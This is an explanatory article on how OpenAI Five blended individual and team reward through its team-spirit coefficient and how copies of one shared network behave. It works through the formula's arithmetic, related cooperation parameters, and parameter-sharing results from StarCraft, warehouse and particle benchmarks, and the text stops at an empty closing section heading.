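# Blending individual and team reward among game agents that share one network

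## Several players, one network and separate rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after it acts, and training makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. When several programs play on one team, the designer can reward each player for its own results, give all players equal shares of a pooled reward, or mix the two. The designer also has to choose between giving every player its own neural network and running several copies of a single one. Copies have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but each has its own observations and memory.

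OpenAI built OpenAI Five in 2018 and 2019 to play the video game Dota 2. Five copies of one network played as a team, and each received a mix of individual and team reward. A coefficient called team spirit set how much of each copy's reward came from its own character's results and how much came from the team's average. OpenAI raised this coefficient during training. Copies of one network may come to act for one another once they share a reward, but judging whether they do requires some knowledge of the game and the training method.

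### The game

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy base. Three lanes guarded by defensive towers connect the bases. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps constantly walk down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. Heroes grow stronger by gaining experience, which raises their level, and gold, which buys items. When an enemy creep dies, nearby allied heroes split the experience equally, according to Fandom's *Experience points*. Only the hero who lands the killing blow, called the last hit, gets the gold. PC Gamer's *Skill School* describes last hitting as the fastest way to make a character more powerful.

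Some heroes benefit more from gold than others. Liquipedia's *Offlaner* ranks the five positions on a team by how much they depend on it. The "carry" ranks highest, as a hero who is usually weak at first and deals enormous damage after buying a few expensive items. The "support" ranks lowest, because it relies mainly on spells and spends gold on things the whole team uses. A support may buy little more for itself in an entire game than a pair of boots and a magic stick. Good human teams accept this because the carry's wealth helps all five players win.

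### OpenAI Five and its record

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which was trained in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The final network had about 159 million weights. It took in about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose an action on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game. It played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases and the order in which heroes improved their abilities.

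Berner and colleagues list these matches against strong human teams, along with the first internal event:

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | An internal team and an audience team | 4 | 0 |
| 5 August 2018 | A team of commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming; Chinese Legends | 0 | 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
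| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

All five of the system's defeats were in August 2018. One came after the audience had deliberately picked awkward heroes for it, as OpenAI reported the next day. Team Secret won two games in a private evaluation four days after that, and the last two defeats came at The International, the game's yearly championship. The following April, the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that the human side abandoned.

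OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement between August and April to eight times as much training computation. We can therefore learn from the match record how good the team became, but very little about what sharing reward contributed.

### How reward changes what a network does

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's introduction to reinforcement learning, describes a loop in which an agent (the program that learns) receives an observation, which may cover only part of the world, and picks an action. The world then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The sum of these rewards over time is the return, and the agent is trained to make it large. Designers usually make later rewards count for less. In an early run of OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) first halved a reward's weight for every 46 seconds of delay, then lengthened this half-life in stages to five minutes. With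 the longer half-life, gold collected now and a tower that falls minutes later can both count in the same decision.

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In OpenAI Five, the network was the policy. Each copy used everything it had observed so far to compute a probability for each available action, and the system drew one action at random according to those probabilities. Drawing at random lets the policy try different actions, which is necessary because training can only compare actions the policy has tried.

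Suppose a hero is standing next to an enemy creep that is nearly dead. The policy attacks immediately with probability 30% and otherwise waits, and the average return from this position is 0.1. This time the hero attacks, gets the last hit, and the return is 0.4. An action's advantage is how much higher the return is on average after that action than from the position overall, estimated here as 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A policy-gradient method works out how to change each weight in the network to make the chosen action more probable, then moves the weights that way in proportion to the advantage. In a similar position, the probability of attacking might then be 31%. If the hero had attacked too early and earned nothing, the advantage would have been −0.1, and the same method would have lowered the probability.

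A single last hit on a creep is weak evidence that the hero played well, because the hero may have been lucky or a teammate may have made the hit easy ten seconds earlier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of the approach, because the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate without a lot of noise. Comparing each return with the expected return removes some of the noise. OpenAI Five also averaged over batches of up to about three million time steps, with five heroes acting in each step.

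The opponents were networks too. In self-play, a network learns by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself. OpenAI Five started from random weights, and in its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly about the map. Within several hours of training they collected gold in the lanes, and within several days they used basic human strategies. The newest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. In most training games, then, all ten heroes ran on the same weights, but the two teams still fought, and each gained by killing the other's heroes.

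### Two heroes and one last hit

One network can have five different rewards because the rewards are calculated outside it. In OpenAI Five, five copies of the network played the five heroes, and each copy received an extra input identifying its hero. The training software calculated rewards from events such as gold gained, a death or a fallen tower, and the observations that Berner and colleagues list do not include the reward. For each copy, the software recorded its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. That sequence of rewards is the copy's reward stream. The software computed advantages for each copy's actions from that copy's own stream, then used all five records to adjust the one set of weights. A designer can therefore change how rewards are divided among the heroes without redesigning the network.

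In this example, a carry and a support are both close enough to a dying creep to land the last hit. Berner and colleagues put the total reward for a last hit at about 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assign all of it to the hero who lands the hit and ignore the experience both heroes gain from being nearby.

With separate streams, a support that strikes first earns 0.4 and the carry earns nothing. Striking has a positive advantage, so the update makes the network more likely to strike when it next plays a support in that position. The carry waited and earned less than it would have on average, so the update also makes the network less likely to wait when it plays a carry. Training on separate streams therefore pushes the two heroes to compete for the creep, even though one network plays them both.

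Pooling the reward streams gives every copy the team's average, so the 0.4 becomes 0.08 for each of the five, whichever hero strikes. Any difference in reward then has to come from how the heroes use the gold. The carry may buy an item that helps the team win the next fight and bring down a tower, which raises the reward of all five copies, while the support might have less use for the gold. If this happens often enough to show through the noise, the updates will favour a support that lets the carry strike, which an observer would probably call generous.

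This contrast was less sharp in the real system, because the rewards for winning the game and for destroying towers went to every hero on the team even when team spirit was zero. A support with a separate reward stream could therefore also learn to leave gold for the carry, if the better chance of winning later outweighed the 0.4 it gave up now. Pooling reduces the reward a copy loses by giving way, so it should make giving way more common, but giving way alone is weak evidence of pooling.

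### Do the copies act for one another?

People who watched OpenAI Five saw generosity in its play. The Dota commentator Blitz (William Lee) said of the 2018 version, in a remark that OpenAI published, "It feels like five selfless players". In April 2019, OpenAI staged a match in which humans and copies of the network played on the same side. Another commentator, Sheever (Jorien van der Heijden), said afterwards that "my Viper", a hero controlled by one of the copies, "gave his life for me at some point".

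Her story has several possible explanations, and one death in an exhibition match cannot decide between them. The policy may have traded a hero's death for something worth more to the team. It may have made a mistake by going along with her when, by her own account, she had misjudged the situation. It may also have responded to her hero much as it would have responded to another copy's, since none of the listed observations marks a teammate as human. OpenAI had trained the system with copies playing every hero and was surprised at how well it played beside humans.

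The way the heroes divided their gold is better evidence because it recurred from game to game, but it is also hard to interpret. In June 2018, OpenAI noted that the system gave support heroes far more early gold and experience than human teams do. Berner and colleagues report that as the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as humans do. This could mean that the supports became less selfish as team spirit rose, but the policy was also becoming much better at Dota. OpenAI also had a competitive explanation for the earlier habit, which was that the team's damage peaked sooner and it could finish games quickly. Nobody held skill constant while changing the reward, so the shift in gold doesn't show whether team spirit caused it.

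Berner and colleagues write that the intentions of such an agent are often difficult to infer, so they trained small additional networks to predict, from a copy's internal memory, whether its hero would soon help to destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against OG, the predictions sometimes left out one or two heroes, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. Such predictions are useful for learning what a copy is about to do, but not whose gain the action serves, because a hero that joins an attack on a tower helps itself and its teammates at once.

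Training that pools the reward streams of several copies raises the questions of whether the copies start to act for one another and how an observer could tell. A policy's choices might favour its own reward, its team's reward, or the reward of other copies of the same network, whichever side they are on. When OpenAI Five fielded a full team, every teammate was a copy, so helping the team and helping the copies on it were the same act. An observer can tell which reward a policy favours only in situations where these rewards conflict.

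"Allegiance" here means whose reward a policy's choices favour in such a conflict. The word describes only behaviour, so a support that leaves a creep for the carry need not be fond of the carry or represent the fact that the same weights control both heroes.

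## The team-spirit formula and the weight it gives a teammate

OpenAI Five's training software worked out a hero's reward in two steps. It added up what the hero had earned, which is the raw reward, and then mixed that amount with what the rest of the team had earned. Berner and colleagues give the second step as a formula. For hero i, with raw reward ρᵢ, the final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × mean(ρ)

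mean(ρ) is the average raw reward of the five heroes on the team, and τ is team spirit, a number from 0 to 1. At τ = 0 every hero keeps its own raw reward, and at τ = 1 every hero receives the team average.

### The exchange rate between teammates

A team spirit of 0.5 looks like an even balance, but a hero's own reward still counts for much more than any one teammate's. The average includes the hero's own raw reward, and it spreads the remaining weight over four other heroes. For a team of n heroes, collecting the terms gives these weights:

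- on the hero's own raw reward, 1 − τ + τ/n
- on each teammate's raw reward, τ/n

Suppose a hero can give up an amount c of its own raw reward so that a teammate gains an amount g. Its final reward rises by g × τ/n and falls by c × (1 − τ + τ/n). Helping pays when g divided by c is greater than the weight on the hero's own reward divided by the weight on the teammate's, which simplifies to 1 + n(1 − τ)/τ. This threshold is the switching ratio. For a team of five, the formula gives:

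| Team spirit (τ) | Weight on own raw reward | Weight on each teammate's | Switching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | none: helping never pays |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

These figures are calculated from the published formula, not measured from the heroes' play. They show when helping a teammate increases the helper's blended reward overall, though a network may or may not have learned this. If several teammates benefit, g is their combined gain, because all four carry the same weight.

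Team spirit doesn't change the team's total reward. The five final rewards add up to (1 − τ) times the sum of the raw rewards, plus τ times that same sum, which equals the raw sum. The strategy that earns the team the most is therefore the same at every τ. However, τ does affect whether a hero raises its own final reward by giving up raw reward for the team. At τ = 1, it does so whenever its teammates gain more than it loses. At τ = 0.8, if a hero gave up 1 point of raw reward to bring a teammate 2, the team's total would rise but the hero's own final reward would fall.

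The ratio also depends on team size. At τ = 0.8 it is 1.5 for a pair and 3.5 for a team of ten, so the same τ gives an agent less incentive to help a particular teammate on a larger team.

### What OpenAI rewarded

Members of the OpenAI team chose the components of the raw reward at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterwards. Some components went only to the hero concerned (solo rewards), and others went to every hero on the team (team rewards).

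| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Damage to the enemy ancient | 5 for its full health | Team |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier inwards | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger creeps ("megas") | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
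| Death of the courier that carries items | −2 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Solo |
| Experience gained | 0.002 per point | Solo |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| Gold spent on items without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | Solo |
| Change in health | 2 for full health | Solo |
| Change in mana, which heroes spend on spells | 0.75 for full mana | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
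| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Denying the enemy a creep by killing one's own | 0.15 | Solo |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Solo |

Kills and last hits carry penalties because both also bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and Berner and colleagues wanted to reduce the combined reward. On this scale, a death lowers a hero's reward by about as much as gaining 167 gold raises it.

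Team spirit redistributes solo rewards among teammates but has no effect on team rewards. When an outermost tower falls, each of the five heroes has 2.25 added to their raw reward. The average of these additions is also 2.25, so the formula gives every hero 2.25 for the tower whatever τ is.

Whether a support should heal a teammate can depend on τ. Suppose the support uses a tenth of its mana to bring a teammate from a quarter of full health to three quarters. The support loses 0.075 in reward for the mana, and the teammate gains about 0.81, because the health reward rises faster when a hero is close to death. The gain is nearly 11 times the loss, which is slightly below the switching ratio at τ = 0.3 and well above the ratio of 6 at τ = 0.5. Counting only these two rewards, the support should keep its mana at τ = 0.3 and heal at τ = 0.5. The healed teammate might also survive to help destroy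 a tower, and the support would receive its 2.25 for that at either setting.

A hero can gain reward by dying to take a tower even without pooling, though it looks like a greater sacrifice. At τ = 0, a hero that loses 1 for its death and receives 2.25 for an outermost tower is 1.25 ahead. At τ = 1, the team shares the death penalty, and each of the five heroes gains 2.05. An observer could not tell from such a death which setting had produced the behaviour.

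Team spirit can still decide closer cases. The calculation above leaves out the hero's lost health. A hero that starts at full health loses another 2 points as it dies, although it presumably earns them back when it revives. If we count that loss, the hero is 0.75 points behind at τ = 0 and 1.65 points ahead at τ = 1.

Two-thirds of the tower reward arrives gradually as the tower loses health, and the last third, 0.75, arrives when the tower falls. Leaving health aside again, a hero that dies to finish off a nearly destroyed tower loses 1 and gains 0.75. The hero gains overall only when the weight on its own raw reward is below 0.75, which requires τ above about 0.31. The team as a whole benefits at any τ, since five heroes receive 0.75 each and one loses 1.

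### Subtracting the other team's reward

Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, but both can collect gold. With only the rewards listed above, two teams that left each other alone might both have earned high rewards. Berner and colleagues prevented this by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. This reduces each team's total by the other team's original total, so the ten rewards always sum to zero.

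The list contains no penalty for losing a tower because the subtraction already imposes one. When the enemy destroys a tower, each enemy hero receives 2.25 and each defender loses 2.25, so saving a tower is worth as much as destroying one.

The subtraction gives each enemy hero's raw reward a weight of −0.2, whatever τ is. With no team spirit (τ = 0), a copy gains 0.2 when an enemy hero loses a point, but gains nothing when a teammate earns a solo point. In most training games, the reward therefore encouraged each copy to make the five copies on the other side do worse.

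The subtraction takes the same amount from all five teammates, so it does not change the switching ratio unless the help also affects the enemy's rewards. The software can subtract before or after applying team spirit with the same result, because team spirit leaves each team's average unchanged.

Berner and colleagues also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes earn much more late in a game, so training would otherwise have concentrated on that stage. At twenty minutes, a death subtracts 0.36 and destroying an outermost tower adds 0.81, which is the same ratio as at the start.

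### The same mix under other names

The formula is older than OpenAI Five. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) compares four ways of modelling players who care about one another's payoffs. One of them, which it attributes to Chen and Kempe (2008), is the team-spirit formula with β in place of τ.

Apt and Schäfer use a version in which each player receives its own payoff plus α times the sum of everyone's payoffs. Dividing by 1 + αn restores the original total and gives the team-spirit formula with τ = αn/(1 + αn). In their notation, the switching ratio is 1 + 1/α.

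They then ask how large α must be before cooperation can hold in a given game. Their answer, the game's selfishness level, is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If the condition holds for every α above some value but not at that value, the level is that value. The selfishness level is a property of the game, and it helps indicate whether the τ a designer chooses is high enough for that game.

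Suppose each player in a five-player prisoner's dilemma can give up 2 points to give 1 point to each of the other four. Apt and Schäfer's formula for the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), where c is what the player gives up and b is what each other player receives. With c = 2 and b = 1, the selfishness level is 1, which corresponds to τ = 0.83. A team spirit of 0.8 would not quite be enough for a player to cooperate. This agrees with the table above, since the others gain 2 points in total for each point the player gives up, which is less than the switching ratio of 2.25.

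Some games, such as the tragedy of the commons, where players overuse a shared resource, have an infinite selfishness level. In these games, no team spirit below 1 makes the best outcome stable. Even when the level is finite, the definition requires only that one equilibrium be the best outcome. Other equilibria may be worse, and learning agents could settle into one of them.

PettingZoo, a software library of environments for training several agents together, has a setting called `local_ratio`. In its *Waterworld* environment, five simulated organisms search for food and avoid poison. Each receives the reward from its own actions times `local_ratio`, plus the average reward times 1 − `local_ratio`. The setting therefore equals 1 − τ, and its default in this environment is 1, so the organisms share no reward.

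The same conversion works in Simple Reference, where two agents each have a target landmark that only the other agent knows. The default there is 0.5, and with two agents this gives a switching ratio of 3. In PettingZoo's published source code, however, an agent's "local" reward depends on how far its partner is from the partner's target, so an agent with no shared reward would still have a reason to tell its partner where to go. As with OpenAI Five's team rewards, we can't work out how much an agent gains by helping from the mixing coefficient alone, because some of that gain may already be in its raw reward.

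*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) extends the mix beyond one team. It gives each agent a credo, which is a set of three weights that sum to 1. The weights apply to the agent's own reward, its team's average reward and the average reward over all agents in every team. Team spirit is the special case with weights of 1 − τ, τ and 0.

The third weight makes an agent's reward depend partly on other teams' rewards. With six agents in three teams of two, for example, a credo of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.53 to an agent's own reward, 0.33 to its teammate's and 0.03 to that of each agent outside the team. OpenAI Five instead gave the other team's rewards a negative weight. Radke and colleagues designed the credo for teams that are not in direct competition.

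Psychologists often describe how much a person cares about others as an angle, called social value orientation. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* uses a version in which a person values a division of points at their own points plus the tangent of the angle times the other person's points. The other person's points have no weight at 0° and the same weight as one's own at 45°. For a hero and one teammate, the tangent is 1 divided by the switching ratio.

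For a team of five, the conversions are as follows:

| Parameter | In terms of τ | At τ = 0.3 | At τ = 0.8 | At τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apt and Schäfer's α | τ/(n(1 − τ)) | 0.086 | 0.8 | infinite |
| `local_ratio` in Waterworld | 1 − τ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Credo (self, team, all agents) | (1 − τ, τ, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Angle towards one teammate | arctan(1/switching ratio) | 4.5° | 24° | 45° |

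The angle depends on whether "the other" means one teammate or the average of the four. Using the average makes the weight four times as large, and full pooling then corresponds to 76°.

Some settings with the same names work differently. In PettingZoo's *Simple Spread*, three agents try to cover three landmarks without bumping into one another. Here `local_ratio` is the weight on an agent's penalty for its own collisions, and the rest of the weight goes to a separate shared reward for covering the landmarks, not to an average of the agents' own rewards. At a `local_ratio` of 0, collisions carry no penalty, whereas at τ = 1 a hero's death still takes a full point from the team's total reward, divided among its five members. Changing `local_ratio` therefore changes the team's overall objective, while changing team spirit does not.

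*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) also uses its angle differently, as a target for how rewards should be distributed. At each step, the training software compares the other agents' average reward with the agent's own and expresses the result as an angle, which is 45° when the two are equal. The agent receives its own reward minus a penalty that grows with the difference between this angle and its target.

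No value of τ reproduces this. Suppose an agent with a target of 45° earns 1 and the others also earn 1 on average. If their average rises to 3, the observed angle rises to about 72° and the agent's reward falls, even though it still earns 1. Under team spirit, the same change would leave a hero's reward unchanged at τ = 0 and raise it at any higher τ.

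## Parameter sharing in OpenAI Five and in cooperative benchmarks

A designer can apply the team-spirit formula whether a team's players run on one network or five. OpenAI Five's agents use and train one set of weights, an arrangement researchers call parameter sharing. Five separate networks of the same size would have had nearly 800 million weights to train instead of 159 million.

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace parameter sharing to Ming Tan, who introduced it in 1993, before deep neural networks were used for multi-agent learning. In 2017, Gupta and colleagues and, separately, Chu and Ye brought it to deep reinforcement learning for cooperating agents, and it soon became routine. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective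 Parameter Sharing*, observe that researchers typically applied it to every agent in a game and mentioned it only as an implementation detail.

### What sharing weights leaves open

Sharing weights and sharing reward are separate choices, and researchers have tried all four combinations. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave every agent on a team the same reward, and trained some teams with one shared network and others with a separate network for each agent. Christianos and colleagues made the same comparison in a simulated warehouse where the robots did not share their reward. Terry and colleagues point out that the simplest form of self-play is parameter sharing in a fully competitive game, so agents with the same weights can also be opponents.

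Agents that share weights may also see different things. Dota 2 shows every player whatever any teammate can see, so OpenAI Five's copies had nearly the same observations. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles, each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a fixed distance. Yu and colleagues still used one network for all the units on a team.

Designers separately choose what information to give the critic, which estimates the expected return so that training can compute advantages. Because only training needs the critic, it can use information that the agents will not have when they play. Researchers call this a central critic. Yu and colleagues trained weight-sharing teams with and without one, and the two versions did about equally well in most StarCraft battles. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their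 own, two-player teams averaged 23.89 points with a central critic and 24.00 without. Five-player teams averaged 23.04 with one and 20.75 without. OpenAI Five had no central critic, because each copy estimated the return from the same memory it used to choose actions.

Finally, running several copies of a network differs from using a single controller that chooses a joint action for the whole team. In OpenAI Five's games against OG, a hero had an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero. Even at the lower figure, five heroes have about 3 × 10¹⁹ combinations of actions. OpenAI Five did not have to compare these combinations, because each copy drew an action only for its own hero.

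### Inside the five copies

At each time step, each copy of OpenAI Five's network did the following, as Berner and colleagues describe:

1. It condensed its observations into a single list of numbers.
2. It added the hero embedding, a shorter list that represents the hero it was controlling. The network computed this from the hero's observed attributes, such as its type, health and position.
3. It processed the combined list and exchanged part of the result with the other four copies.
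4. It passed the list to an LSTM, a kind of network layer that carries a memory from one step to the next. This layer held 84% of the network's weights, and each copy kept its own memory.
5. It computed probabilities for its actions and an estimate of its return.

A small part of the input differed between copies, including the distance from each copy's hero to every other unit, the terrain near that hero, and the copy's own previous action. Berner and colleagues say the network may not have needed these observations, but they did not test this.

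The exchange in the third step, called a cross-hero pool, covered the first quarter of the list. For each position in that quarter, all five copies received the highest value any of them had computed. If the five values were 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, every copy continued with 0.7. This let a copy use observations that only a teammate had. Since the exchange came before the LSTM, it did not share any copy's memory.

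The copies therefore had several ways to coordinate that did not depend on how OpenAI divided the reward. They saw the same map, they would respond alike to the same situation, and some information passed between them 7.5 times a second. Good teamwork, such as all five heroes attacking one enemy at the same moment, is therefore poor evidence that any of them would give up its own reward to benefit another hero.

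OpenAI also varied the heroes at random between training games, so a single set of weights had to learn to play all 17. Berner and colleagues do not report training five separate networks for comparison. The evidence on how parameter sharing affects a team comes from smaller games.

### Telling the copies apart

Suppose the carry and the support from the earlier example receive identical inputs and have identical memories. A shared network must then give both the same probability p of striking the dying creep. If exactly one of them should strike, the probability of that outcome is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The network can do better only if its input indicates which hero it is playing.

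Terry and colleagues call this kind of input "agent indication." In OpenAI Five, the hero embedding served this purpose. Many other systems give each agent a number.

Terry and colleagues prove that if each agent has an optimal policy of its own, a single policy given a tag of this kind can match all of them. They start with a game in which no two agents can ever receive the same observation. Each observation then identifies the agent that received it, so a single policy can act exactly as that agent's own policy would. Attaching the agent's number to each observation gives any other game this property without changing anything else about it, so the same argument applies.

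In the example, the policy can now respond to a nearly dead creep according to the role it is playing, always striking as the carry and always waiting as the support.

The proof also covers agents with different numbers of inputs or actions. The designer pads the shorter inputs with zeros, and each agent ignores the outputs that do not apply to it. OpenAI Five handled heroes with different spells similarly, using hand-written filters to remove the actions a hero could not take at that moment.

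Terry and colleagues say that agent indication allows "convergence to optimal policies", but their argument contains no learning rule and shows only that a suitable policy exists. A network of limited size may be unable to represent that policy, and training may fail to find it.

### How much sharing helped in cooperative games

Yu and colleagues compared shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft maps. They trained each version six times from different random starting points and report the median percentage of battles won:

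| Map | One shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| 2s3z | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 1c3s5z | 100.0 | 99.1 |

Agents that shared a network won more battles on every map, though by less than one percentage point on the two easiest. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, results varied widely across the six shared-network runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

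On MMM2, one shared network learned all three of the team's jobs far better than ten separate networks learned one job each. This is surprising at first because the jobs differ. The team has seven marines, two marauders and a medivac, which heals the others and does not attack. One likely reason is that the shared network had more data. Ten agents produce ten records of every battle, and a shared network trains on all of them, while a separate network trains only on its own agent's record. Yu and colleagues note that combining the agents' data makes each training batch larger. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how well separate networks would have done with ten times as many battles.

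A broader comparison found a smaller benefit. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine training algorithms on 25 tasks, with and without parameter sharing. When they shared weights, they also gave the network each agent's identity. Averaged over algorithms and tasks, sharing led to higher returns in every group of tasks except simple two-player matrix games, but the researchers write that these average differences "do not seem statistically significant".

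Sharing helped some algorithms on some tasks more than the averages suggest. Papoudakis and colleagues saw apparently significant improvements, especially in harder StarCraft battles and in tasks where agents seldom earn any reward. They also attribute these improvements to the shared network learning from more experience. In the warehouse tasks, five of the nine algorithms learned almost nothing even with sharing, so they could hardly contribute to the average difference.

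In both comparisons, from 2020 and 2021, all the agents on a team received the same reward, so they measure the effect of sharing weights when reward is pooled.

### When one network is a poor fit

Christianos and colleagues looked for tasks where parameter sharing would do harm. In one of them, blind-particle spread, each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour, but no agent can see any agent's colour. A red agent with its own network can learn by trial and error to always go to the red landmark, while a shared network has to learn a different destination for each agent's number.

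They compared four arrangements: separate networks, one network without agent indication, one network with it, and their own method, selective parameter sharing. The table below shows the highest total returns the agents reached. Returns in the first three rows are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Separate | Shared, no tag | Shared, with tag | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
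| Blind-particle spread, 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| The same, 30 agents, 5 colours in unequal groups | −388 | −1,339 | −722 | −379 |
| The same, 30 agents, 5 colours, different inputs for each colour | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Coloured warehouse, 4 robots | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Coloured warehouse, 16 robots | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
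| StarCraft, MMM2 | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

In blind-particle spread, the tag helped a great deal, but a shared network still did worse than separate ones, and the gap widened as the task required more distinct behaviours. Training did not find the policy that Terry and colleagues prove possible.

The network may have failed because it was too small to hold all the behaviours. Christianos and colleagues tested this with ten agents and up to eight colours by widening the network so that its number of weights grew in proportion to the number of colours. It still failed to learn the task. They conjecture that the agents interfere with one another, because an update that improves one agent's behaviour changes weights that another agent's behaviour depends on. They did not measure this interference directly.

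The larger coloured warehouse had the opposite result. Its robots have different abilities and earn reward only for delivering shelves of the right colour, which almost never happens by chance. With 16 robots, separate networks learned almost nothing, while a shared network with a tag reached an average of 21.3, though its runs varied widely. Sharing helped despite its drawbacks because useful experience was so rare.

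Selective parameter sharing tries to get both benefits by giving each group of similar agents its own network. Before the main training, the agents act at random while a separate model learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. The model represents each agent by a short code, and agents whose actions have similar consequences end up with similar codes. A standard clustering method then groups the agents by their codes. In the experiments, these groups matched the agents' colours or types, although the model never observed the colours. The method had the best average in 11 of the 12 tasks Christianos and colleagues tested and came a close second in the other.

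The groups depend on what the agents can do and what earns them reward at the start, so the method can't separate identical agents that would do better in different roles. It could also miss a difference that appears only later in training. Allowing too many groups did little harm, but allowing too few lowered returns.

Blind-particle spread does not show that OpenAI Five should have used a separate network for each hero. The shared networks in the colour experiment started at about 18,000 weights and had to learn which colour went with each agent's number. OpenAI Five's hero embedding described the hero, so what the network learned from one hero could help it play a similar one.

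### How the benchmarks pay their agents

Most of these games pool the agents' reward, but some do so only because researchers configured them that way:

| Benchmark | Reward rule |
|---|---|
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge | Every agent on the team receives the same reward. |
| Particle environments: Speaker-Listener | Both agents lose reward in proportion to the listener's distance from its target. |
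| Particle environments: Spread | All agents lose reward for each landmark's distance from the nearest agent, and for collisions. |
| Particle environments: Predator-Prey | All the predators receive reward when one of them touches the prey. |
| Google Research Football, as Yu and colleagues used it | Every agent receives the sum of all the agents' individual rewards. |
| Level-based foraging | The agents that collect an item split its reward in proportion to their levels. Papoudakis and colleagues gave all agents identical rewards instead. |
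| Multi-robot warehouse | Delivering a requested shelf earns 1. Papoudakis and colleagues gave all agents identical rewards; Christianos and colleagues did not pool them. |

The rules for the particle environments come from Papoudakis and colleagues. PettingZoo's version of Spread has a `local_ratio` setting that can keep collision penalties separate. The football rule fully pools rewards and multiplies each one by the number of agents, which doesn't change the best strategy.

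In games that give only a team reward, such as the StarCraft battles, team spirit has no effect because there are no individual rewards to redistribute. The reward for a tower in Dota 2 is unaffected for the same reason. Experimenters can use games with only a team reward to compare networks or critics, but not to study how pooling rewards changes an agent's behavior.

Level-based foraging can show the difference between individual and pooled reward. Agents collect food items, and a group can pick up an item if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Under the original rule, an item is worth its level divided by the total level of all the food. Suppose that total is 6, and a level-2 agent is standing next to a level-2 item. If it collects the item alone, it earns 1/3. If a level-1 agent joins in, the newcomer earns 1/9 and the first agent's reward drops to 2/9, so the newcomer gains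 but the team's total stays the same. With pooled reward, the newcomer would have no reason to join in and could look for other food.

The immediate team reward is 1/3 in both cases, so an experimenter could see the change in behavior only by recording who collected each item. Papoudakis and colleagues ran the game only with identical rewards, and Christianos and colleagues only with individual ones. Both groups compared the training methods by their returns.

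## Whose reward a shared network learns to raise

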